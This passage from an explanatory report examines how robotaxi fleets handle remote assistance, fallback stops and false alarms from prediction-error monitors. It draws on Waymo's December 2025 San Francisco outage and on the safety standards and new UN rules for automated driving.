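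Companies also differ in what the person can do. Tesla lets its operators drive a stuck robotaxi directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu and WeRide, another Chinese company, use remote operators who can drive the vehicles, though it calls the details opaque.

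### Slowing down or stopping

A vehicle also needs a response that works if no one answers its request for help. Aurora's trucks would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional car that encounters something ambiguous generally comes to a controlled stop before requesting help. If the agent can't resolve the problem, the car stays in a minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to it. Zoox's robotaxis can pull over without any connection to the control centre.

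Waymo's cars also look for a place to pull over when they lose a stable connection or detect a collision, even if no agent has confirmed the collision. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but the Cruise crash of October 2023 showed that the car must first make sure nobody is underneath it.

The right fallback depends on the problem. A car with one dirty camera may be able to reach a parking space, while a car with failing brakes may need to stop where it is. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* therefore argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match different kinds of degradation.

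A company can also restrict the whole fleet, as Waymo did after the construction-zone and flooding incidents of 2026. Such restrictions keep cars away from places where they have failed, so the alarm doesn't have to be perfect. But someone has to notice the first failures, and the restrictions rule out many trips that would have been safe.

### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny for one car can be large for a fleet. Waymo's freeway recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles, all those capable of driverless freeway trips. Suppose each drives 10 hours a day and its monitor makes 10 checks a second:

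3,871 × 10 × 3,600 × 10 ≈ 1.39 billion checks a day

Ten hours of driving a day per car is a reasonable assumption. In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 vehicles were driving more than four million miles a week. That is about 190 miles a day for each car, which takes ten hours at an average of 19 mph.

The table shows the false alarms that would result if every alarm led to a request and each request took an agent 30 seconds.

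| False-alarm rate | Alarms a day in the fleet | Alarms a day per car | Agents' time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.9 million | 3,600 | 116,000 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 139,000 | 36 | 1,160 hours |
| 1 in a million | 1,390 | 0.36 | 12 hours |

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or 1,680 hours of work a day. False alarms would take up more than two thirds of that time at a rate of one in 10,000, but less than 1% at one in a million. If the cars only saved a ten-second clip for each alarm, they would produce just under four hours of video a day at the lower rate, which is easy to store and review.

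For hard braking, even a false-alarm rate of one in a million checks would mean about 1,390 needless emergency stops a day, or one for every 530 miles driven. If dangerous mispredictions occurred once every 100,000 miles, the fleet would have about seven a day, and only about one alarm in 190 would be real even if the monitor missed none. This calculation assumes that each check covers the whole car. A monitor that tested 30 road users separately would make 30 times as many checks and would need a much lower false-alarm rate for each.

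A persistence test can reduce false alarms by requiring the error to stay above its limit for several checks in a row. Suppose the error is above the limit in one check in a thousand. If the checks were independent, two in a row would be above it only once in a million. But if each high reading has a 50% chance of being followed by another, it takes ten further checks to reach one in a million, which adds a second of delay at ten checks per second. If the chance is 90%, it takes 66 further checks, or 6.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 92 metres. A persistence test is therefore good at removing brief sensor glitches but poor at removing harmless events that last several seconds.

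A graded response reduces the stopping distance added by that delay. The car slows gently at the first sign of trouble and brakes hard only if the signal persists. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared stops in 16 metres. If it first waits one second for confirmation, it needs 30 metres. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during that second, it needs about 25 metres. The gentle response recovers about 5 of the 14 metres lost by waiting, and a false alarm causes only a brief slowdown. But frequent slowdowns would still annoy passengers and the drivers behind them.

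Engineers can also require two signals to agree before raising an alarm. If an OOD detector and a prediction-error monitor each give a false alarm once in a thousand checks, and their errors are independent, both will give one together once in a million checks. But their errors may not be independent, since glare could easily set off both falsely. The combined alarm also has to wait for the slower signal, and it misses any danger that only one of them can detect, such as an ordinary-looking cyclist who swerves.

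A better combination might use one signal to adjust the other. For example, if an OOD detector has already flagged a strange object, the monitor could act on a prediction error after 0.2 seconds instead of one second. Alarms for strange objects would come sooner, but alarms for ordinary-looking hazards would still take the full second. Testing whether an error affects the car's plan can remove many false alarms without waiting for more observations.

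### The San Francisco power outage

These calculations treat false alarms in different cars as unrelated. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo cars encountered dark traffic lights at the same time.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation from an agent before crossing. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests spiked and the backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

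Waymo's data for the state regulator list 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so there was an average of about two stoppages per car. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars.

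SFCTA reports that the stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

The average load does not explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had produced requests, spread evenly over 11 hours, agents would have received about 11 a minute. Seventy agents taking 30 seconds per request could have answered 140 a minute. The requests may have come mostly in a short period in the evening, each may have taken much longer in gridlocked streets, or many agents may have been busy with other cities or not certified for this kind of request.

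The way Waymo organised the queue may also have contributed. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause delays to spiral beyond what a shortage of agents would explain. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to proceed when it can't move because the robotaxi ahead is still waiting. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

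Both software and operations seem to have contributed. Asking for confirmation is cautious when one car encounters a broken signal. Waymo had introduced the practice early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and it had worked in smaller outages. It failed when the same condition triggered requests across a large fleet. Testing a monitor on one car at a time wouldn't reveal this problem.

Waymo can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars can cross dark intersections without a request. The message changes what the cars predict, so a dark signal should no longer be a surprise. But a wrong message would give every car the same false prediction. For example, if power returned to some streets before the message expired, cars would need to follow the working lights instead of the message.

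As another safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, according to its letter. This limits new trips but doesn't immediately help cars already waiting at an intersection.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448 requires developers to reduce the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Patel and colleagues list the usual measures as better sensors, changes to what the system does, redundant components, fail-safe mechanisms and extensive testing. A developer could use prediction errors to trigger a fail-safe mechanism, but the standard does not require this. It also requires companies to monitor for new hazards in the field, without specifying what the car must calculate.

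UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must cover what happens when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, measurements that would show during operation if a claim in the safety case were false. If a company claimed that its predictor rarely makes errors large enough to affect the car's plan, the rate of such errors would be a natural indicator. UL 4600 doesn't require that measurement or set a limit for it.

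A vehicle needs to recognise when it is leaving its ODD because the safety case is usually valid only within it. Checking the weather, location and road type directly is often a better way to do this than relying on prediction errors. A car can leave its mapped area while every other road user moves as forecast, and it can make a large prediction error on a sunny street well within its ODD.

The United Nations vehicle-standards forum approved rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists their main requirements: an audited safety management system, evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, continuous monitoring after deployment, and onboard storage of safety-relevant data. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

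According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports from operation than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, similarly contrasts the draft's "safety assurance" approach with explicit performance metrics. Under the draft, manufacturers are left to choose their signals and justify the choice.

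The rules have two legal forms. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. A parallel global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to bring all or part of the regulation into national law, or notifies the forum that it can't.

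The rules call the minimal risk condition a "mitigated risk condition". According to a proposed explanation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. The examples include a parking space, the shoulder and the car's own lane. Stopping in a traffic lane could therefore count, even though it may be wrong if an ambulance is approaching.

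In *ADS* (2026), the engineering organisation SAE pointed out a related gap in the draft reporting requirements. Manufacturers had to report when a car failed to reach a minimal risk condition when necessary, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place. Smith has argued for four years that SAE's own definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Smith thinks a system that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3 of SAE's scale, which relies on a human as a fallback, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

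China's new mandatory standard is more specific about the manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the person responsible for taking over from a level 3 system fails to respond, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

The data-storage requirement in the UN rules could also make prediction errors easier to study. If manufacturers stored the car's forecasts along with its sensor data, investigators could calculate how large the errors were before a crash and when an alarm would have sounded. They could not do this from sensor data alone, because it would not include what the car had expected.
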